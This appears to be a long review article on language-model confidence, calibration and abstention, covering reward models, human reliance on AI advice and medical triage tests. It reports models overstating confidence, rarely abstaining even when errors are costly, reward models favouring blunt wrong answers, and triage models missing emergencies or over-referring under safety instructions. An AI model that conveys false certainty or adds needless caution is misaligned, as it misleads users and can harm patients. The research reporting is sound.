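Much of language models' overconfidence seems to arise when developers train them to follow instructions and hold a conversation, after they have learned to predict text. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after this further training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised the calibration error, measured from the models' internal probabilities, by 13.1 points. Presenting the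 questions as a chat added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

The researchers suspected that a model trained to play the assistant learns to stand by whatever the assistant has said. To test this, they showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, on average by 15.8 points when measured from internal probabilities, 18.1 from stated percentages and 26.8 from phrases such as "somewhat high". The effect varied widely across models, with stated percentages differing by 35 points in one version of Qwen3 but by under two in the largest Llama model.

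The researchers tested all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers the models rated were wrong. Extra confidence in them was therefore mostly misplaced, and calibration was better when the answer seemed to come from the user. This suggests an easy remedy: tell the model that its answer came from someone else before asking how confident it is. Unlike a fixed deduction, this corrects a known source of the error. But the experiment used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, and large commercial models may behave differently.

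Part of the bias may come from the reward models that developers use in the second stage. A reward model is a program that scores draft answers in place of human raters, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, though a sensible scorer should do the opposite. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the reward models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

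This bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues located the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Afterwards the reward models favored direct wording on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged wording where they couldn't. So they had some usable information about their own uncertainty, which the bias against hedging had masked. The study didn't train a chatbot with these reward models, and the leading companies may use better ones, so the link to chatbots is indirect.

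### Doubt that follows contradiction

The same model can also become far too unsure. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then showed it an answer from an invented second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and they chose both. They used Gemma's internal probabilities to measure how its confidence changed, and compared this with the change predicted by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

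Suppose a model is 80% sure, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

On average, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have. In this example, disagreement would lower Gemma's confidence to about 37%, and the model would switch to the other answer. On a question with two options, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so it shouldn't change the model's confidence. Yet when an adviser with that accuracy disagreed, Gemma usually abandoned its answer if its initial confidence had been below 77%.

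In those trials the researchers had hidden Gemma's first answer from it. In an ordinary chat the first answer stays visible, and showing it to Gemma raised the model's confidence by about 21 points. Gemma still gave disagreement twice the weight it should have, but the two errors partly cancelled. After a contradiction, the model was nine points overconfident when its first answer was visible and 30 points underconfident when it was hidden. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement.

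If a patient replies that a friend was told something different, a chatbot's confidence may therefore drop much further than the friend's opinion warrants. If the patient then rejects a correct answer, the result is a false negative. A threshold applied to the lower figure would produce the same error, because it treats doubt about the evidence and deference to an objection alike.

### Ten models told the price of a mistake

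Even an overconfident model might be safe to use if it declined to answer when the stakes were high. Wang and colleagues tested this in RiskEval, the experiment behind their results in the previous section. They told each model the scoring rule, including a penalty λ that ranged from 0.1 to 100, let it reply "ABSTAIN" and asked for a numerical confidence. They didn't mention the action threshold, so each model had to work out that a penalty of 100 calls for 99% certainty. At each penalty, they gave the ten models 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

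The models abstained only slightly more often as the penalty for errors rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so they didn't compensate for answering too often by reporting lower confidence. Wang and colleagues then tried a more direct prompt, which told the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer and to abstain if it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

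The table shows the results for penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divide each score by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. On this scale, a model that always abstained would score 0, and one that got everything wrong would score close to −1. For the last column, the researchers discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the threshold applied |
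|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 3n | 88% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
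| Qwen3-Next, reasoning mode | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Applying the threshold from outside raised the scores by between 0.31 and 0.69, but they all stayed below zero because the stated probabilities were too high. If the probabilities had been accurate, the threshold would have removed every answer with a negative expected value, and the rest would have averaged zero or more at any penalty, barring bad luck. With a penalty of 10, for example, the threshold is 91%. If answers marked 95% are right 95% of the time, each earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points on average. If they are right only 60% of the time, each loses 3.4 points on average.

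GPT-5 nano came closest to zero because its confidence figures were the lowest. They averaged 51%, so few of its answers can have reached a threshold of 91% or more, and the rule must have kept it from answering almost all the questions. The low figures did prevent losses here, but switching the model off for these questions would have prevented them too.

The problem was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions that the models answered more accurately. Averaged over all penalties, nine of the ten models scored above zero when they decided for themselves, and the threshold added between 0.02 and 0.16. Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of 0.06 on these questions, compared with 0.51 on Humanity's Last Exam.

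### No abstentions on a medical exam

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar test on eleven models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and Kimi K2. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option to 1,273 medical exam questions. Each model answered every question five times, once with no stated penalty and once with each penalty of 1, 5, 25 and 100.

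In about 70,000 answers, no model chose "I don't know". Error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 25 points per wrong answer, a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses an average of 0.56 points per question (0.94 − 0.06 × 25), so even the most accurate model would have scored better by choosing "I don't know" for every question.

Some models abstained more often on the harder GPQA questions when the penalty was higher. GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% of them with no penalty and on 20.76% with a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek V3 went from 1.56% to 10.94%. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that models can detect their uncertainty more easily on difficult questions. GPT-4o still abstained far too rarely, answering about four in five questions when only near-certainty would have justified an answer.

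Two examples from a set of school arithmetic problems show that a model's written doubts can be only loosely related to its decision to answer or abstain. With a penalty of 5, DeepSeek V3 rightly noted that a problem about two salaries didn't say how much one of them had grown. It wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", but then gave a figure, which was marked wrong. With a penalty of 25, DeepSeek R1 worried about the wording of a problem about kittens and abstained, although it could easily have found the answer by adding 7, 21 and 12.

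### Do newer models hold back more?

Neither penalty experiment included a model released in 2026. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The penalty is fixed, so the test measures how readily a model declines to answer, not whether it declines more often when more is at stake. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and health. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so each error carries a penalty of 1. Only three models scored above zero then.

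Scores have since risen a long way. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the test, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered far fewer questions, and its published figures imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on fewer than 5%.

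The gap between the two models looks modest with a penalty of 1, but it grows quickly as the penalty rises. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, a person who acted on every answer would gain between 15 and 20 points per hundred questions with Gemini 4 Carbon and lose about 130 with Fable 5.1. Someone who only wanted the most right answers, and could check them easily, would still choose Fable 5.1.

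Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, though a model can achieve a low rate by answering few questions.

Recent releases have moved in both directions on this measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, so the newer model was better at declining questions it would have got wrong. It also found that the rate rose from 63.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy improved from 65.4% to 67.2%. At a penalty of 1, the extra right and wrong answers cancelled out and the overall score did not change. At any higher penalty, Fable 5.1 would have scored worse than Fable 5.

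## What do people do with advice that understates its confidence?

In the most direct experiment on this question, people passed up more of an adviser's correct advice when it understated its confidence by ten points, but accepted its wrong advice about as often as before. The case for lowering an AI's stated confidence depends on people acting on fewer wrong answers as a result, which did not happen in this experiment. Other experiments suggest that the harm from understatement depends on how much more accurate the adviser is than the person, and on how sure people are of their own judgement.

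### Ten points too low, ten points too high

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People chose a city, saw an AI's choice with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right city for 70% of the photos. Three groups of 42 people saw confidence levels that averaged 60%, 70% and 80% respectively, and could vary by up to 15 points from photo to photo. Everyone practised on ten photos and then did thirty more, without finding out which answers were right.

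A second experiment, with another 126 people, differed only in the practice round. The researchers told people whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them the results for the practice photos.

| Told about the bias? | Average stated confidence | Correct advice that people did not switch to | Wrong advice that people switched to | Gain in accuracy after advice |
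|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 83.3% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| No | 70% | 73.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| No | 80% | 73.2% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |
| Yes | 60% | 80.3% | 32.1% | 7.0 points |
| Yes | 70% | 72.7% | 29.1% | 12.5 points |
| Yes | 80% | 80.4% | 31.6% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, underconfidence raised the rejection of correct advice from 73.0% to 83.3%. Both figures must include people who had already picked the right city and kept it, because accuracy could not otherwise have risen by 11.9 points. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, so advice could correct only about 35% of their answers. When the calibrated adviser was right, 27.0% of people switched to its answer, which is roughly three quarters of the possible corrections. Only 16.7% switched when the underconfident adviser was right, or roughly half of the possible corrections.

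People accepted 29.6% of the underconfident adviser's wrong answers and 28.2% of the calibrated adviser's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They accepted 41.3% of the overconfident adviser's wrong answers, and its overconfidence led to no extra corrections.

Real people evidently don't apply a sharp confidence cut-off like the invented user in the first section, for whom a ten-point deduction screened out most of the wrong answers. Perhaps those who accepted wrong advice often had no idea which city they were looking at, and would have taken a hint from an adviser with almost any level of confidence.

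### How costly would an error have to be?

In this task, 70 of every 100 pieces of advice were right and 30 were wrong. With the underconfident adviser, people made about seven fewer corrections (10.3% of 70) than with the calibrated one, and they accepted no fewer wrong answers. On these figures, no penalty for errors is high enough to make underconfidence the better choice.

The groups were small, though, so the true effect could be anywhere from a drop of about six percentage points in the share of wrong advice people accepted to a rise of about nine. With a six-point drop, underconfidence would prevent about two acceptances of wrong advice per hundred. It would then be worthwhile if each acceptance did about four times as much harm as a correction did good.

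Underconfidence does better when compared with overconfidence. It loses the same seven corrections but prevents about three and a half acceptances of wrong advice, so it is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a correction does good (λ above 2). In that case, a designer who can't calibrate a model and has to err on one side has some reason to choose underconfidence.

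These calculations count ignored advice only as a missed benefit, but everyone in the photo task had to name a city, so people who ignored a correction they needed stayed wrong. If all wrong final answers do equal harm, the best adviser is the one that leaves the fewest of them, whatever the penalty for each. In this task, that was the calibrated adviser. The same reasoning applies to a patient who ignores a correct warning and follows a mistaken hunch, but not to a lawyer who can leave a doubtful case out of a brief.

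Mistakes in the experiment, such as confusing Chicago with New York, harmed nobody, and Li and colleagues point out that people may be more cautious in fields such as healthcare. They might then respond more strongly to a low confidence figure, which could prevent more errors but also lead them to reject more good advice. The adviser was also only about five points more accurate than the people it advised.

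### Telling people about the bias

In the first experiment, most people thought the adviser's confidence was about right. Only 29% of those with the underconfident adviser recognized it as underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident adviser recognized it as overconfident. In the second experiment, after people had seen the explanation and the practice results, 76% and 74% respectively identified the bias correctly.

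Telling people that the adviser understated its confidence made no significant difference to how much advice they accepted or how accurate they became, even though they could have corrected for it by reading 60% as 70%. It did lower their trust in the adviser's answers, from 4.99 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale, although the answers were just as accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social standards and take a lack of confidence as a lack of skill.

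The explanation made people less willing to accept the overconfident adviser's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 31.6% of its wrong advice instead of 41.3%, but passed up 80.4% of its correct advice instead of 73.2%. The two changes nearly cancelled out, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

In this experiment, disclosing the deduction left people as badly off as before and less trusting, though it may make the deduction more honest. But the explanation was vague, and its example of an underconfident AI, one that might claim 70% and be right 90% of the time, had a gap twice as large as the real one. Ten practice photos are also too few to reveal a ten-point gap. A plain instruction to add ten points to every figure might have worked better.

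### Doubt expressed in words

People can get over an adviser's underconfidence if it ends and they see enough results. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), players answered hard questions about capital cities with help from an AI agent. The agent introduced its answers with phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and the player decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look it up scored nothing, so λ was 1. Players got feedback after each of 50 rounds.

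The researchers recruited 25 people for each of three versions of the game. In the first version, Marvin sounded sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong, and players made good decisions 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. In the underconfident version, it hedged five right answers in those rounds. In the last 30 rounds of every version, Marvin's expressed confidence matched whether it was right.

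| Version | Good decisions in the miscalibrated rounds | Good decisions in the later, accurate rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Underconfidence did more damage at first, but players recovered from it completely, while those who had encountered the overconfident Marvin never fully recovered. They even began to rely on more of its hedged answers, all of which were wrong, perhaps because its wording no longer meant much to them.

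This is some of the best evidence for erring towards doubt, but it doesn't support permanently understating confidence. Marvin stopped being underconfident after 20 rounds, which allowed players to recover. Players also found out when they had ignored a right answer, while people who ignore good advice in ordinary life often don't find out.

To test how people react to wording alone, Zhou and colleagues showed another 25 people only the opening words of Marvin's answers and gave no feedback. People relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after confident openings, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after hedged ones. They treated a hedge almost like a refusal to answer, which was harmless in the game because looking things up carried no penalty. But if a model hedges an answer that is 70% likely to be right, most people may discard it.

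Plain statements such as "The answer is" persuaded people about as often as confident ones. A model that doesn't mention its confidence may therefore sound certain, whatever its designer intended. People also seem to slightly dislike hedging. In the human ratings that the researchers examined, hedged wording appeared in 5.0% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. Developers use such ratings to build reward models, which may help explain the bias against hedged answers that Fein and colleagues found.

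### When exaggeration improves decisions

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found a case for overstating confidence. They suspected that people make poor use of accurate probabilities, so they searched for the distortion of confidence that would lead to the best final answers.

Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which of two periods a painting came from, by placing a marker on a scale between them. The closer the marker was to one end, the surer they were of that answer. They then saw the AI's position on the same scale and could move their own marker. Other tasks involved recognizing American cities, spotting sarcasm in online comments and judging from census data whether someone had a high income. The AI's opinions were really averages of answers other people had given earlier, and were roughly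 calibrated.

The researchers used responses from about 250 people to build a model of how people use advice. People adjusted their answers only about half the time. The researchers then used the model to find the best way to change the AI's stated confidence. The resulting formula placed even opinions close to a coin toss well away from the middle of the scale.

New participants, 50 for each task, saw advice with either its original confidence or an exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved the final accuracy of Americans on nearly all the tasks. The researchers repeated two of the tasks with British participants, and exaggeration raised their accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

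This seems to contradict the photo experiment, in which exaggeration reduced the benefit of advice. The most likely explanation is that the advisers differed in quality. On paintings, the AI was right 90% of the time and people alone were right 64% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the AI was right in about 84% of disagreements. Pushing people towards its answer would then help overall unless a harmful switch did more than five times as much harm as a helpful one did good. For the adviser that Li and colleagues used, which was right 70% of the time against 65% for people, the limit is only about 1.3 times. These figures are rough because an AI made from other people's answers probably shares some mistakes with the people it advises.

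Exaggerating confidence can therefore help people who give too little weight to a much better adviser, as long as errors do little harm. By the same logic, understating confidence does the most harm when the adviser is much more accurate than the user.

A smaller test on paintings suggests that people may have benefited mainly from the push itself. When the marker always sat almost at the end of the scale, regardless of the AI's real confidence, people's accuracy improved about as much as with the tailored exaggeration, even though such a marker can't show which answers are doubtful. But each version had only about 25 participants, too few to show that the two are equally good.

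Vodrahalli and colleagues also describe cases in which the AI should understate its confidence. In one of their theoretical examples, people follow whichever opinion is given with more confidence, but they underrate their own accuracy. When they are 60% sure of an answer, they are right 84% of the time. An AI that reported its true confidence of 70% would persuade them to switch to its answer, making them less accurate. It should report less than 60%, so that they keep their own answer.

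Choosing the right adjustment would require knowing how accurate each user is at each level of confidence. The AI's figures would also have to be calibrated before anyone adjusted them, and many language models' figures aren't. Vodrahalli and colleagues don't recommend either kind of distortion in practice. They accept that their exaggerated figures can mislead people and warn that the methods "are not currently suitable for practical use". Their search treated both kinds of error as equally bad, and they note that a setting where mistakes have serious consequences would need a different adjustment.

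### When the user has an opinion too

Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not be enough when people combine it with their own judgement. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider decision rules under which a person never becomes less willing to act as their own confidence or the AI's rises. They prove that in some situations all such rules, although they seem to be the only sensible ones, give worse results than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a useful guide.

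Suppose a treatment does one unit of good if it works and four units of harm if it doesn't, so it is worth giving when its chance of success is at least 80%. The doctor is either unsure or fairly sure that it will work, and the AI reports either a 60% or an 80% chance of success. All four combinations are equally common. The invented figures below show how often the treatment would work in each.

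| | AI reports 60% | AI reports 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is unsure | 30% | 90% |
| Doctor is fairly sure | 90% | 70% |

The AI is calibrated, because the columns average 60% and 80%, and the doctor's confidence is also informative, because the rows average the same. But the best rule is to treat when only one of them is confident and hold back when both are. This rule gains 100 units over 400 patients. If the doctor never becomes less willing to treat as confidence rises, the most they can gain is 50, by treating whenever at least one of them is confident.

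Patterns like this can arise because the doctor knows things about the patient that the AI doesn't. Subtracting ten points from the AI's figures, or adding ten, would change only the table's column labels, so neither understating nor exaggerating confidence can solve the problem.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that AI confidence should be "human-aligned", meaning that when the person and the AI are both more confident in one group of cases than in another, the first group should not have a lower chance of success. Calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence can achieve this. In the example, the AI would report 30% or 90% to an unsure doctor and 90% or 70% to a fairly sure one. It would have to ask how sure the doctor was before giving a figure.

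The researchers looked for violations of this condition in about 15,000 answers from 471 Americans who had done the painting, city, sarcasm and income tasks. The city task had only one violation, and it was the only task on which people with AI advice did better than the AI alone. This fits the theory, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game. The experimenters varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw, and found that people made better decisions when the alignment was closer.

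The 2026 paper itself asks how quickly someone could learn the best rule through experience. Suppose people have four levels of confidence and the AI has ten. Without alignment, they have to learn what to do in each of 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. The paper measures the cost of learning by regret, which is the total value lost over T decisions compared with always using the best rule. With H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, the regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as

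√(H × B × T).

With perfect alignment, there is a way of learning for which it grows no faster than

√(H × T × log T),

so the number of AI levels no longer matters.

The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster on everything except the income task, even though the alignment was never perfect. People may learn more slowly than these algorithms. The algorithms also received the right answer after every decision, whereas a doctor who withholds a treatment doesn't find out whether it would have worked.

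If people did learn from outcomes how far to trust a system's stated confidence, they would also learn to correct for a system that always understated it by the same amount. The understatement would therefore mainly affect people who use the system too rarely to learn this, or who never see how its advice turns out.

### How sure people are of themselves

Understating confidence can also do more harm when people overrate their own judgement. Suppose someone feels 85% sure of an answer, but is right only 65% of the time when they feel that sure. If the AI disagrees and honestly reports 90%, it may change the person's mind. If it lowers the figure to 80%, the person will seem to have good reason to ignore it.

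In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied people's self-confidence in three experiments. Participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first experiment, 94 people received advice from an AI with well-calibrated confidence, but only some of them saw the confidence figures. Those who did followed wrong advice less often than the others but also rejected correct advice more often, so the two groups were about equally accurate.

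An accurate confidence figure can therefore make people warier than an answer with no figure. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that people treat plain statements as confident ones. Designers may get some of the caution they want by showing accurate confidence, without understating it.

Ma and colleagues then tried correcting people's confidence instead of the AI's. They compared three methods in an experiment with 241 people and no AI advice. Asking people to explain why they might be wrong improved their calibration, but people found it mentally demanding. Inviting them to bet on their answers didn't significantly improve calibration. Training them with 20 practice judgements, and feedback on whether each one was right and whether they had been over- or underconfident, improved calibration without making the task more unpleasant.

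In the final experiment, some of the 117 participants received this training before they saw the AI's advice. The trained participants rejected correct advice less often than the others, and their accuracy improved, but they accepted wrong advice just as often. Training users may therefore make them less likely to reject correct advice, without the side effects of exaggerating the AI's confidence, but it does not solve the problem of people accepting wrong advice, which conservative confidence is meant to address.

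Li and colleagues, Vodrahalli and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and Ma and colleagues all recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. None of them tested professionals on their own work, where the results could differ. A specialist may be about as accurate as the AI, so ignoring it would do less harm. But specialists can also misjudge their own accuracy, and Ma and colleagues cite research that found no consistent link between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions. Clinicians also tend to dismiss warnings that come too often, so if an AI always sounds doubtful, they could overlook its doubt when it is justified.

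## Which mistakes does cautious medical AI prevent, and which does it cause?

Making a medical AI less confident sends more people to a doctor if its answer was reassuring, but keeps more at home if it was a warning, as the chest-pain example in the first section showed. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found mistakes in both directions, often in the same model, and the models' confidence was a poor indicator of which answers were dangerous.

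### One deduction, opposite effects

Suppose 2,000 people with stomach pain ask a chatbot whether they have appendicitis. It tells half of them, with 95% confidence, that they don't, and tells the other half that there is a 15% chance they do. Both figures are accurate. If staying at home with appendicitis is nine times as bad as an unneeded trip to hospital, people should go when their chance of having it is at least 10%.

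If the designer subtracts ten points from every figure, the two groups' apparent risks swap. The reassured group now sees 85% confidence that they don't have appendicitis, which implies a 15% chance that they do, while the warned group sees only a 5% chance.

| Answer | Figure shown | What people do | Missed cases | Unneeded visits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably not appendicitis" | 95% (accurate) | Stay at home | 50 | 0 | 450 |
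| "Probably not appendicitis" | 85% (lowered) | Go to hospital | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| "May be appendicitis" | 15% (accurate) | Go to hospital | 0 | 850 | 850 |
| "May be appendicitis" | 5% (lowered) | Stay at home | 150 | 0 | 1,350 |

The deduction prevents 50 missed cases and causes 150, and the hospital sees as many people as before.

A designer could lower only the reassuring figures. That would prevent the 50 missed cases but cause 950 unneeded visits, or 19 for each case found. This is too many if a missed case is only nine times as bad as an unneeded visit. If it were 20 times as bad, people should go to hospital at any risk above about 4.8%, and the first group would already go if given the accurate figure.

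### Emergencies sent home and healthy people sent to the doctor

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 descriptions of patients, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a friend's opinion. For each version, it had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

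When only one level of care was correct, ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent cases. It advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies. It also told patients to see a doctor in 83 of 128 responses about people who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

No uniform shift would correct both errors. Moving every answer up one level of urgency would have caught the 33 missed emergencies, but it would also have changed about 123 correct recommendations to see a doctor within 48 hours into needless referrals to the emergency department. Adding test results and vital signs to the descriptions cut the share of needless referrals among patients who needed only home care from 95% to 34%, but it didn't reduce missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed 56% of emergencies with this information and 47% without it, a difference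 that could be due to chance.

The emergency figure comes from only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 further responses about textbook cases such as stroke and meningitis.

The format of the test also matters. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original descriptions to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models chose too low a level in 17% of responses when they had to pick a letter, as in the original test. When patients described the same cases in everyday language and the models answered freely, the figure was 50%. But all of those misses were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring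 counted as the 24-to-48-hour level. In 60% of the free answers, the models also made more urgent care depend on something they asked the patient to check or report. Such conditional advice may work well in a conversation, but a test with a single reply can't show whether it does.

An earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a differently written asthma case and got the opposite result. Three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but in no more than six of 25 when they had to choose a lettered option. The experiment didn't test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't refute the 52% figure, but that figure isn't a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies.

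Newer models did better on questions about breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of 150 responses and too much in 5.3%. Grok 4.1 recommended too little in 13.3% and too much in 7.3%. Among each model's 50 high-risk responses, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

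### Telling a model to be safe

A short instruction can shift a model's mistakes from one kind to the other. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) showed 11 models what a patient had said so far and asked for a reply. It did this at 269 points, first with the patient's words alone and then with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. At 146 of these points the right reply was to recommend professional care, and at the other 123 it was not. The table converts the published rates for five of the models into counts.

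| Model | Missed referrals, without → with instruction | Needless referrals, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34 → 8 | 53 → 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42 → 7 | 42 → 59 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69 → 11 | 20 → 53 |
| Gemini Pro | 115 → 93 | 8 → 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 → 26 | 76 → 43 |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 26 fewer referrals and made 17 more needless ones. This was probably worthwhile, since a missed referral usually does more harm than an unneeded appointment. Ten of the 11 models missed fewer referrals, and nine made more needless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been referring people very readily, missed more referrals with the instruction.

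This is some of the best evidence for caution in medical advice, but the instruction may have helped partly by making replies shorter. The researchers cut off replies at about 225 words, which may have affected 14% of replies without the instruction and 4% of those with it.

At 74 of the points, the model should have asked a question, because the patient hadn't said enough for anyone to choose between reassurance and a referral. On average, the models asked one only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often they recommended a routine appointment instead.

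*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to correct this in Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each possible action. On 135 of the points in *CARE-Bench*, Jev identified only three of the 37 at which it should have asked for more information. When the researchers asked it separately whether the patient had said enough, it identified 36 of the 37, but it also flagged a need for more information at 54 of the other 98 points, where the patient had said enough. With a stricter threshold, set on other cases, it identified 26 of the 37 and flagged only 15 of the 98 needlessly.

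The looser threshold therefore added ten useful questions and 39 needless ones. That is worthwhile if failing to ask a necessary question does at least about four times as much harm as asking a needless one. It probably does in most conversations, because answering a question takes the patient a minute, while an unneeded appointment can take an afternoon. In an emergency, though, a series of questions could delay help.

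### When the right answer is missing

In a study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, GPT-5 looked less cautious than GPT-4o by one measure and more cautious by another. When the correct option in medical exam questions was replaced with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option only half as often as GPT-4o. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, did so on 83% and 76%.

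A user who acted only on answers given with more than 80% confidence would have accepted fewer than half as many wrong answers from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o. GPT-5's average confidence was lower to begin with, and it fell by 12 points when the correct option was missing. GPT-4o's fell by only five points, and Llama's rose by six. GPT-5's lower confidence would therefore have protected the user, and part of that protection came from the 12-point drop, which subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score can't reproduce.

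In a separate test with the correct options restored, the researchers warned the models that clinical details might be missing and that they should answer cautiously if uncertain. Even the strongest warning lowered GPT-5's and GPT-4o's average confidence by only about one point. The questions hadn't changed and the models were about as accurate as before, so there was little reason for their confidence to fall, though Tahermazandarani and colleagues regard the small drop as a failure to take in uncertainty.

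Removing the correct option also differs from removing facts about the patient, because a doctor might have all the necessary information and still find that the right diagnosis isn't on the list. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested each situation with 100 questions and offered the models a suitable option in both. Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 82 times in one test and 80 times in the other. In the test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, the best model did so only 38% of the time, and in the experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, no model ever chose "I don't know". The prompt for Opus 4.8 mentioned this option and included an instruction to select it if appropriate, so the improvement may not come only from a better model.

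### Confidence in dangerous answers

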